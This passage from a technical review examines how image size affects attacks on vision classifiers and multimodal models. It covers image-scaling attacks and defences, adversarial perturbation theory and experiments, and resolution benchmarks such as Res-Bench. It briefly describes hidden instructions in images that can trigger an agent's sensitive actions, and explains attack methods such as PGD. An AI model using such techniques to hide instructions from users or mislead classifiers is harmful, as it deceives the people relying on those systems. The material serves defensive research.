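The comparison between image sizes is labelled inconsistently. According to the paper, it used a second version of the attack, which starts from a photograph of a dog, but the 512-pixel results match those of the first version. If the 768-pixel images came from the second version, comparing them with that version's 512-pixel results gives ResNet-50 a gain of only 0.4 points and VGG19 a loss of 0.9, while InceptionV3 still gains 26.3. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that larger images have more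 room for a second subject, though they may well.

A bigger difficulty is that a high success rate may not mean the classifier failed. Yu and colleagues want the small image to look like a dog to people too. If it does, "dog" is a sensible answer, and a classifier that saw what people see would score 100% on this measure of vulnerability. A weak classifier that recognised neither subject would score zero and appear perfectly robust. InceptionV3 has the lowest rate of the five mainly because it often failed to recognise the dog.

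Yu and colleagues show examples and use CLIP, itself a vision model, to measure how well the images match their descriptions, but they did not ask people what they saw at either size. They also don't explain how they scored "dog", which is not one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and if any of them counted, a classifier that was unsure about a blurred animal could be marked as fooled for naming any one of them.

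A fairer test would ask several people to label each version without seeing the other. If most of their labels changed from "guitar" to "dog", the model's label should change too. The errors would be cases where the model's label changed but people's labels did not, or the reverse.

### Defences and what they leave open

Smoothing before shrinking is the most useful change for ordinary users, since it also removes much of the accidental difference between libraries. Quiring and colleagues consider area averaging a strong defence because it gives every source pixel the same weight. In their tests, the remaining traces of the hidden picture were too faint to make the classifier assign its label, but they added some noise, which sometimes stopped the classifier from recognising the original subject. Averaging can also blur detail that the model needs, and reading every pixel takes longer.

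Quiring and colleagues also designed a filter that repairs the image before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizer will read and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of its neighbours. To control that value, an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in the neighbourhood, which tends to be visible. The processing time grows with the square of the reduction factor, so the filter is slowest on the largest photographs. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that this kind of repair lowers image quality. That concern matters most for tiny objects, because a median can erase a detail one or two pixels wide.

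*Adversarial Preprocessing* says its defence prevents every variant of the attack, but this applies only to attacks on the resizer. An attacker can also use small perturbations that mislead the model itself. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a 2022 conference paper, combined the two kinds of attack and found most existing defences of the resizing step ineffective.

Another approach is to detect altered images and reject them. *Decamouflage* proposed one such system. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report reliable detection when the attack replaces the whole shrunken picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector. Detection was also strong when only a small part had changed. But the system still has to do something after rejecting an image, which may be a problem for a robot or car that needs an answer immediately.

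Trail of Bits argues against relying on the choice of resizer and recommends limiting the size of uploads so that no shrinking is needed. A limit equal to the resolution the model receives removes the cause completely, while a higher limit removes only part of it. In an example by Quiring and colleagues with a one-pixel window, the second picture was visible in the large image at a 1.3-fold reduction but not at a fourfold reduction.

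If a service sets a strict limit on image size, people with large photographs have to crop or shrink the pictures themselves, and the resizer on their phone or computer may be no better than the one the service would have used.

Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the image the model receives, including in tools without a graphical interface. This is the only one of these defences that also helps with the images in *Resolution Attack*, because the user would see the dog. It would also reveal many accidental failures, such as a sign that has become unreadable. The preview has to come from the same processing as the model's input, because a browser that shrinks the original itself may use a different resizer and show a different picture.

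Previews help little when software processes thousands of images unattended. For systems that can act on a user's behalf, Trail of Bits therefore advises asking for confirmation before any sensitive action that text in an image might have triggered. This limits the damage from hidden instructions but doesn't prevent wrong answers to ordinary questions. Saving the image the model received alongside each answer would at least let someone check later whether the resizer or the model caused an error.

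## Deliberate small perturbations and the number of pixels

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to see, that someone has calculated to make a model give the wrong answer. It exploits the network itself, whereas the image-scaling attacks above exploit the resizer. Every extra pixel gives the attacker three more numbers to adjust, so larger images may be easier to attack. Most experiments that measure the change per pixel support this, but larger images can be harder to attack when the change is measured over the whole image.

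The usual attack requires a copy of the network. The attacker's software calculates the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change if each pixel value increased slightly. It changes the values in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes. The common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), also keeps the total change within a set limit.

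### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A colour image w pixels wide and h pixels high contains n = 3wh numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1 in the formulas below. An ordinary image file stores each number as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is one level, or 1/255.

The largest pixel change, which papers write as the ℓ∞ norm, is the biggest change to any single number. The Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change, so

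MSE = (Euclidean length)² / n.

If every number in an image changes by one level, the largest change and the MSE are the same whatever the image's size, but the Euclidean length of the change grows with the image. It is 1.5 for a 224-pixel square image and 39 for an 8K photograph. If the length is limited to 1.5, an attacker could change only about 150,000 of the photograph's 100 million numbers by one level each.

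Comparing robustness across image sizes with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length therefore requires deciding how that limit should grow with the image. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, explain why no choice is neutral. If the limit stays fixed, the attacker can change each pixel less on average as the image grows. Raising the limit in proportion to the image's width keeps the average change per pixel constant, but it also lets the attacker change more pixels by the maximum amount.

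### Why more pixels might help an attacker

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues traced the problem to how engineers set a network's initial weights.

Suppose a single neuron multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start out random, with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the total on the same scale however many inputs there are. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the total by about

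d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

Random noise of the same size would change it by only about ε, because most of the shifts would cancel out.

Doubling an image's width and height doubles both √d and the attacker's effect. For an 8K photograph, √d is about 26 times as large as for a 224 × 224 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in untrained deep networks, both fully connected and convolutional. Their proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose shortcuts between layers break one of its assumptions.

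The theory predicts this growth when the limit is on the largest change. Under a fixed limit on Euclidean length, it predicts no growth, because the gradient's Euclidean length does not depend on d. Experiments can test this. Between images of 64 and 400 pixels on a side, n rises 39-fold, so the MSE needed to fool an untrained network should fall 39-fold while the Euclidean length stays the same.

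Training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. The gradients still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to attack, but accuracy on unaltered images did not change. Because copying pixels adds no detail, the increase in vulnerability came from the networks rather than from harder images.

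Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, slowed this growth. Strong enough training eliminated it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

In a further test on 256-pixel photographs from ImageNet, shrinking the images before adversarial training gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than training on them at full size.

### The argument from geometry

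A different argument applies to any classifier. An image stored as n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. When n is large, almost every point in the cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it, a property called concentration of measure. The share of the cube that lies more than ε from such a region is at most exp(−πε²) for any n, while the cube's diagonal grows as √n.

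If the region for "pumpkin" fills less than half the cube, the other labels together fill more than half, so nearly every point in the pumpkin region is close to a border. Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2019. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it in terms of an MSE limit γ. For images of one class, the probability that the classifier is already wrong, or that an attacker can make it wrong within the limit, is at least

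1 − U × exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

U is the highest density of the class's images relative to an even spread over the cube, so an even spread has U = 1. In that case, the bound is 99.7% for 64-pixel images with γ = 0.0001 (a typical change of about 2.5 levels), and practically 100% at 224 pixels.

But images spread evenly over the cube would nearly all be coloured static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to match, so the images of one class crowd into a tiny part of the cube. If they fit into a volume of exp(−λn), then U is at least exp(λn), and the bound is no higher than

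1 − exp(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

When λ is greater than πγ, the exponential grows with n and soon makes this expression fall far below zero. Every probability is at least zero, so the bound then gives no information.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated λ by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images varied most. The average λ for seed photographs rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels, and two other datasets showed similar increases. With λ = 0.80, the bound gives information only if γ is above 0.80/π, or about 0.25. An attacker allowed that much change could erase any picture completely, because replacing it with plain grey changes each number by at most 0.5, which is an MSE of at most 0.25.

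These estimates of λ are rough. The method needs more images than each image has dimensions, so the team made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. That gives about ten images per dimension at 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 pixels, which may make the box look too small. Still, a large error need not change the conclusion. At γ = 0.0001, the estimate of λ would have to be more than 2,000 times too high for the bound to become useful.

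An empty bound does not mean that classifiers are safe. According to a 2023 result by Pal and colleagues, also described in the paper, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a very small volume. The classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for photographs. The alternative is to test real networks by attacking them.

### Attacks on 192 networks

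Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did this with three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, originally 3456 by 4608 pixels. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes at 512 by 512. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures at 1024 by 1024, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side.

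For each dataset and size, the researchers trained four types of network: MobileNetV3, EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and a small classifier attached to a CLIP image encoder. They trained each type in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, on JPEG-compressed pictures and on denoised pictures), which made 192 networks in total. They trained and tested each network at a single size to avoid the train-test mismatch described earlier.

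The attack then looked for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel each test picture it had classified correctly. MSE90 is the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of those pictures, so a higher value means a more robust network. The table gives MSE90 in millionths for the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
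| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

From 64 to 400 pixels, MSE90 fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, sixfold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. The VegSeed figure is inflated because it compares two different networks, an EfficientNet that was best at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 that was best at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, MSE90 fell from about 242 to 43.2, or about sixfold.

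No defence removed the trend. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 32 combinations of network and training method had a lower MSE90 at 400 pixels than at 64. Adversarial training usually helped most. For ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 400 pixels, it raised MSE90 from 1.7 to 56.8 millionths, while denoising raised it only to 2.6 and JPEG compression lowered it to 1.2. On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, however, the CLIP classifier with JPEG compression reached 3.1 millionths and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.2. The paper suggests that image size may have a stronger effect on tasks that depend on weak cues, such as identifying an image generator.

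Part of the decline in the adversarially trained networks may come from the training itself. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is a Euclidean length, as is usual for this version of PGD, the attack changed each training picture by a length of at most 2. That is an MSE of up to 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400, so the networks with larger inputs were trained against weaker attacks per pixel. This can't explain why the normally trained networks also became easier to attack.

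Some of the smallest perturbations may not work on ordinary image files. For the normally trained ResNet-50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, MSE90 was about 0.05 millionths, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.06 of a level. Ordinary formats store whole levels, so saving the picture would round most of that change away unless the attack had concentrated it in a few pixels. The paper describes no rounding step.

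MSE90 also leaves out pictures that the network got wrong before the attack. Networks with larger inputs were generally more accurate on unaltered pictures, so they may still label more pictures correctly overall under a very weak attack.

### The same perturbations measured by Euclidean length

The next table converts the MSE90 of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on VegSeed into other units. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, apply √MSE and √(n × MSE) to its figures.

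| Image width | Numbers in the image | MSE90 (millionths) | Typical change (levels) | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | about 242 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 73.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The 400-pixel images are more than twice as easy to attack as the 64-pixel ones when measured by the typical change to each number, but more than twice as hard when measured by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

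The same reversal occurs across most of the experiment. Apart from the CLIP classifiers, which always receive 224-pixel images, the Euclidean length was greater at 400 pixels than at 64 in all 24 combinations of network and training method on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it was smaller at 400 pixels in seven of the 12 combinations, all MobileNets or ResNet-50s. In those seven, the larger images were easier to attack by either measure, and MSE90 fell by more than the factor of 39 predicted for untrained networks. In the other cases, it fell by less than that or by almost exactly that factor.

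For most purposes, change per pixel is the better basis for comparison. If software doubles an image's width and height by copying pixels, a given visible change keeps the same MSE and the same largest change, but its Euclidean length doubles. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also let their Euclidean limit grow with √d to keep the ratio of picture to noise constant. None of these measures matches human eyesight exactly. A claim that larger images are "easier" to attack means little without the unit of measurement.

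### Giving the attacker more numbers to change

Training a new network for each image size changes the network as well as the number of pixels. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, kept the network fixed. It was a Vision Transformer with a 384×384-pixel input, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and it had to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from those in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different categories. Images in both datasets are 32×32 pixels and are enlarged to fit the network's input. Fort attacked either the small original or the enlarged copy, changing each color value by at most one level.

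The score was the chance that the detector would correctly order a random pair of pictures, one from each dataset. Guessing would give 50%. Attacking the small originals lowered the score from 98.0% to 93.1%, and attacking the enlarged copies lowered it to 41.3%. With a second scoring method, the score fell from 97.1% to 90.1% for the originals and 71.8% for the enlarged copies.

The enlarged copy contains 144 times as many pixel values. An attacker can change them to imitate almost any change to the original, and can make many other changes, so it is unsurprising that the enlarged copy is easier to attack. The size of the difference is more informative, although Fort altered at most 128 pictures.

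Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept both the network and the image size fixed and let the attacker change only a random share of the numbers. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, success depended on

limit × share, when the limit was on the largest change, and
limit × √share, when it was on Euclidean length.

An attacker who controls a quarter of the numbers therefore needs four times the largest change to any one number, or twice the Euclidean length, to succeed as often. Success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the numbers. This matters for large photographs, where an attacker might control one road sign but not the whole street. However, the numbers in this test were scattered at random, and results could differ for a single patch of the same size.

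*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) offers an explanation for why extra numbers help an attacker. Real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have numbers. Training teaches a network how to respond to those variations but leaves its response to other changes largely uncontrolled, which an attacker can exploit. In the paper's mathematical model of a two-layer network, adding more unused dimensions shrinks the largest change an attack must make to any one number towards zero. The Euclidean length of the required perturbation also shrinks, but levels off above zero.

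They tested this by adding grey borders to small pictures of handwritten digits, which adds pixels without changing the digit's detail or size. As the border widened, the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed for an attack fell and then levelled off, as predicted. This differs from the VegSeed result, probably because enlarging a seed spreads it over more pixels, whereas the digit stayed the same size.

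Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The number of values per picture rose 25-fold, but one estimate of the number of independent ways the pictures varied rose only from 21 to 23. When the largest allowed change was the same, the networks with larger inputs were easier to fool.

### Choosing which wrong answer the model gives

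The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce a particular label, such as "pizza". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated their attack for every possible target on the most robust networks. The table shows how many times larger the MSE had to be for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, at a 90% success rate averaged over the targets.

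| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

For the hardest target at 400 pixels, the ratios were 3.2, 4.4 and 6.5. For every pairing of original class and target, a perturbation could change the classification to the target.

The paper concludes that forcing a chosen label takes only a limited amount of extra perturbation, and that this extra amount tends to shrink as images grow. The ratios support this for VegSeed and Food-30 but not for ResynthDB, which the paper attributes to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. It also notes that the difference between the two MSEs shrinks on every dataset. This is weaker evidence, because the difference would shrink even at a constant ratio if both MSEs fell. The gap on Food-30 grows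 from 1.7 to 3.2 when converted to Euclidean length.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the geometric argument to targeted attacks. If every label's region fills at least a share V of the cube, a targeted attack needs only about √(ln(1/V)/π) more Euclidean length. With 15 equal regions, the extra length is 0.93 at any image size, so its contribution to the MSE becomes negligible as n grows.

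Like the earlier bound, this theorem gives no information once a class is packed into a tiny volume. It also needs V to stay above some fixed value as images grow. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But its own measurements suggest that real pictures occupy only tiny volumes, so a classifier could label them correctly while giving nearly all the static in the rest of the cube a single label.

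### When larger test images improve robustness

Singh and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers can resist attacks better on images somewhat larger than those they were trained on. They trained several networks at 224 pixels and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one of the best, a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, with a modified first stage. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to the number of levels shown in the table.

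| Largest change allowed | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2 levels | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4 levels | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6 levels | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8 levels | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Accuracy under attack peaked at 256 or 288 pixels for every limit. The best size was also 256 or 288 for the eight networks in the main comparison, and it improved accuracy under a four-level attack by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

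The larger test image raises ordinary accuracy, as Touvron and colleagues found for networks without adversarial training, but it also gives the attacker more pixel values to change. Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy helps separate these effects. Under a four-level attack, 73.9% of the correct answers remain correct at 224 pixels, 74.5% at 256 and 73.3% at 320. Under an eight-level attack, the share falls from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 36.1% at 320. The larger image's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from its higher ordinary accuracy.

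This is compatible with the results from the 192 networks. An increase from 224 to 288 pixels raises √d by only 29%, and adversarial training weakens the effect of size. When Singh and colleagues instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length and raised the limit in proportion to the image's width, larger test images brought only marginal gains.

The evidence on multimodal models is less clear. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built models from the same language model and different image encoders, then attacked them with changes of up to eight levels. Under the strongest attack, the model with a 336-pixel CLIP encoder did better than the 224-pixel version on five of six tasks. With SigLIP encoders, the 384-pixel version did better than the 224-pixel version on only three.

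Even with the improvements, the models were close to useless on some tasks. On COCO image captioning, the attack reduced the score from 116.4 to 6.3 with the smaller CLIP encoder and from 119.0 to 12.5 with the larger one. The paper's results section reports that higher resolution made CLIP more robust on most tasks, but its conclusion states that higher resolution did not correlate with robustness. The encoders were also trained separately, so they may differ in more than resolution.

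### Attacks on ultra-high-resolution images

A limited search for adversarial tests on images of 4K or above found none, though some may exist. The largest images it found were 1024 by 1024 pixels, about an eighth as many pixels as 4K. In *HRFA*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) produced these by altering the internal features of an image generator rather than by adding noise to a photograph. The term "high resolution" can refer to much smaller images in this field, such as the 299 by 299 pixel images it describes in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018).

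The trend between 64 and 400 pixels is a poor guide to attacks on an 8K photograph, partly because many systems shrink the photograph first. If the software averages each block of source pixels into one, the attacker has to shift the average of the whole block. The smallest perturbation that does this, measured by either largest pixel change or MSE, changes every pixel in the block by the same amount. It is as large as the perturbation needed on the small copy, so the extra source pixels don't help the attacker.

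With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the attacker needs to change only the pixels that the software copies. In the earlier example of an 8K photograph reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, the MSE is about 660 times lower over the whole photograph than over the small copy, but the largest change to any pixel is the same.

Systems that tile a photograph or process it at native resolution give the network many more pixel values that an attacker can change than systems that shrink it first. A test at 4K would be most useful for these tiling and native-resolution systems.

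## Multimodal models shown the same picture at many sizes

Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model, came last of eight models in one test of resolution robustness and first of ten in another. Both tests asked the same question about the same picture and varied only the image size. For Res-Bench, Li and colleagues shrank the pictures, which removes detail. Schild and de Melo enlarged them or surrounded them with white space, which removes no detail unless the model's own software then shrinks the result. The two tests also score robustness differently, and both sets of metrics are easy to misread.

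### Twelve sizes of 1,200 pictures

Res-Bench takes its questions from 13 existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues kept only pictures more than 1,344 pixels wide and high, and dropped any question that two strong models could both answer without seeing the picture. This left 2,868 of the 69,840 candidate questions, from which human reviewers chose 1,200. The questions cover six abilities equally, from recognising the general scene to reading text and solving mathematical problems. Software then shrank each picture to 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112.

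Besides accuracy, the benchmark reports three metrics. Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between size and accuracy:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sizes, here 12, and d is the difference between a size's rank by pixels and its rank by accuracy. If accuracy rises at every step, ρ is 1.

Absolute Continuous Error (ACE) adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, whether they are rises or falls:

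ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + ... + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|.

Relative Continuous Error (RCE) is ACE divided by average accuracy, so that a strong model's larger swings don't count against it unfairly.

The table gives accuracy as a fraction. Its last two columns are not in the paper. They split ACE into the overall gain in accuracy from the smallest size to the largest and the remainder, which is back-and-forth movement in accuracy.

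| Model | Input method | Accuracy at 112 | Accuracy at 1,344 | ρ | RCE | ACE | Net gain | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.895 | 0.358 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.972 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native resolution | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.951 | 0.547 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.062 |
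| Kimi-VL | Native resolution | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.951 | 0.437 | 0.226 | 0.204 | 0.022 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiling | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.944 | 0.306 | 0.159 | 0.118 | 0.041 |
| InternVL-2.5 | Tiling | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.909 | 0.323 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.017 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiling | 0.363 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.428 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed size | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.916 | 0.282 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.038 |

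GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them with much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current services can do.

### What ACE mixes together

ACE counts steady improvement as error. MiniCPM-o never did worse on a larger picture than on the next smaller one, yet its ACE of 0.222 is the third highest in the table, all of it due to the model's improvement from 112 to 1,344 pixels.

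When accuracy ends higher than it started, ACE is equal to

net gain + 2 × (sum of all the falls),

because the model has to make up each fall with an equal rise. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell twice, by 2.1 points at 1,120 pixels and by 1.0 at 1,344. Its ACE is therefore 0.237 + 2 × 0.031 = 0.299. Li and colleagues describe it as the model with the most fluctuation, which is true, but about four fifths of the figure is improvement.

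Even the falls in accuracy may be partly chance. One percentage point is 12 questions out of 1,200. Li and colleagues averaged three runs for open models whose output varied, but they ran the two proprietary models only once, and the paper doesn't report how much the repeated runs differed. ACE adds up this noise at every step between sizes. ACE also depends on how many sizes a test uses, since adding a size between two others can raise it but never lower it.

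The other two metrics, rank correlation (ρ) and RCE, also have problems. Li and colleagues treat a higher ρ as better, but a model unaffected by resolution would have a ρ around zero because its scores would show no trend. Resolution barely affected GPT-4o on questions about the general scene, where it scored 83% at 112 pixels and 80% at 1,344, yet its ρ was −0.175. RCE ranks mPLUG-Owl3 as the most robust of the eight models, though it is the least accurate at every size. The paper attributes this to the model's narrow range of scores, which is the same problem that relative robustness has with weak image-text models.

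### Which models and questions depend on size

Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models are more accurate on large pictures, while tiling models are more stable and do better on small ones. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision fit this pattern, but MiniCPM-o, which also uses tiles, does not. It was about as weak as the native-resolution models at 112 pixels, and it beat Kimi-VL at 1,344 pixels with almost the same ACE. With only two models in one group and three in the other, the difference between groups could easily come from training data or the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy also fluctuated more than Kimi-VL's, so its lower ACE reflects a smaller overall gain in accuracy.

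The kind of question matters more than the model's architecture. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, straight lines fitted to all the models' scores rise by about 46 points for reading text, but by only 2 points for coarse perception, such as naming the style of a picture. For text, the change is more sudden than a straight line shows. When asked to extract key information from documents, Kimi-VL scored 1% at 112 pixels, 43% at 336 and 77% at 1,344, with hardly any drop between sizes. Its ACE on that task was 0.753. People can't read a page of print 112 pixels long either, so almost all of this "error" comes from the text becoming readable.

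For reasoning and fine-grained perception, scores were only weakly related to image size and moved up and down between neighbouring sizes. Some of these tasks have few questions, though. The statistical-analysis scores change in steps of about four points, so they are based on roughly 24 questions.

### Padding, super-resolution and fine-tuning

A small picture gives a native-resolution model less detail and fewer tokens. To separate these two effects, Li and colleagues added blank borders to pictures of 224 and 448 pixels, which adds tokens but no detail. They also enlarged the pictures with DiffIR, a super-resolution model. The baseline scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL.

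| Accuracy (%) | Starting at 224 pixels | Starting at 448 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.5 | 53.2 |
| Best result with padding | 45.3 | 55.3 |
| Padded to 1,344 pixels | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| Super-resolution to twice the size | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Real picture at twice the size | 53.2 | 59.8 |

According to the paper, scores rise with moderate padding and then decline, possibly because too many blank tokens dilute attention. The largest change in either direction is 2.1 points, and the scores fluctuate as padding increases, so there is little evidence for a best amount of padding. The results are fairly good evidence that blank tokens alone have little effect, at least on this model.

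Super-resolution recovered between a third and two fifths of the accuracy lost by halving the size. It lowered accuracy on the 16-pixel pictures described above, and the results probably differ because a 224-pixel picture contains much more detail. But for the 448-pixel pictures, padding to the same final size of 896 pixels scored only half a point less than super-resolution, a difference of about six questions. The experiment did not test ordinary enlargement, so some of the gain may come from larger letters and objects instead of restored detail.

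Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 628 pictures with spatial questions, using each picture at all twelve sizes. In the matching category, which covers comparisons between objects and spatial relations, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7% and RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, while ACE fell only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.220. RCE improved from 0.461 to 0.433, mainly because it is divided by accuracy, which rose.

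They call this a promising way to teach resolution robustness. To show that the mixture of sizes helped, they would have needed a second model fine-tuned on the same pictures at one size. The training pictures also came from two of the benchmarks that supplied Res-Bench's questions, so the model may have improved at that style of question. RCE rose for coarse perception and for text. (The paper's table labels the figures for each category ACE, but its text calls them RCE, which fits the other results.)

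### Enlarging pictures without adding detail

Schild and de Melo tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks. They enlarged the images to between 1.5 and 6 times their original size, either by bicubic interpolation or by placing the picture on a white canvas. The canvas extended in both directions or only one, with the picture in its centre or top-left corner. Reviewers who compared samples with the originals found that the changes almost never affected the answer.

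The design is meant to separate four causes of failure. A picture that exceeds the model's limit loses detail when the software shrinks it. The patch grid can shift relative to the content. The model's position codes can fail at positions far outside those seen in training. The extra tokens from a larger picture can dilute attention, as they did in the classifiers Bruce tested.

| Change | Scene covered by each token | Blank tokens | Patch boundaries | Shape |
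|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Less | None added | Move | Same |
| White space in both directions, picture in corner | Same | Many | Same | Same |
| White space in both directions, picture in centre | Same | Many | May move | Same |
| White space in one direction | Same | Fewer | Depends on position | Long and narrow |

The table applies as long as the model's software doesn't resize the result. In that case, comparing the corner with the centre tests patch alignment and position, and comparing one direction with two helps separate the effects of blank tokens from those of unusual shapes.

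The main metric, the Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC), follows only the questions that a model answers correctly at the original size. Let Aⱼ be its accuracy on those questions at the jth of M enlarged sizes. Then

AUSC = 1/(M − 1) × sum of ½(Aⱼ + Aⱼ₊₁), for j from 1 to M − 1.

For example, a model might get 500 questions right at first and still get 450, 400 and 350 of them right at three larger sizes. The accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so AUSC is (0.85 + 0.75)/2 = 0.80. A score of 1 means the model kept every correct answer.

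| Model | Original accuracy | AUSC, interpolation | Both directions, centre | Both directions, corner | One direction, centre | One direction, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.448 | 0.827 | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.752 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.562 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.536 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.604 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
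| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.466 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.627 | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.499 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.569 | 0.578 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.499 | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.521 | 0.507 |

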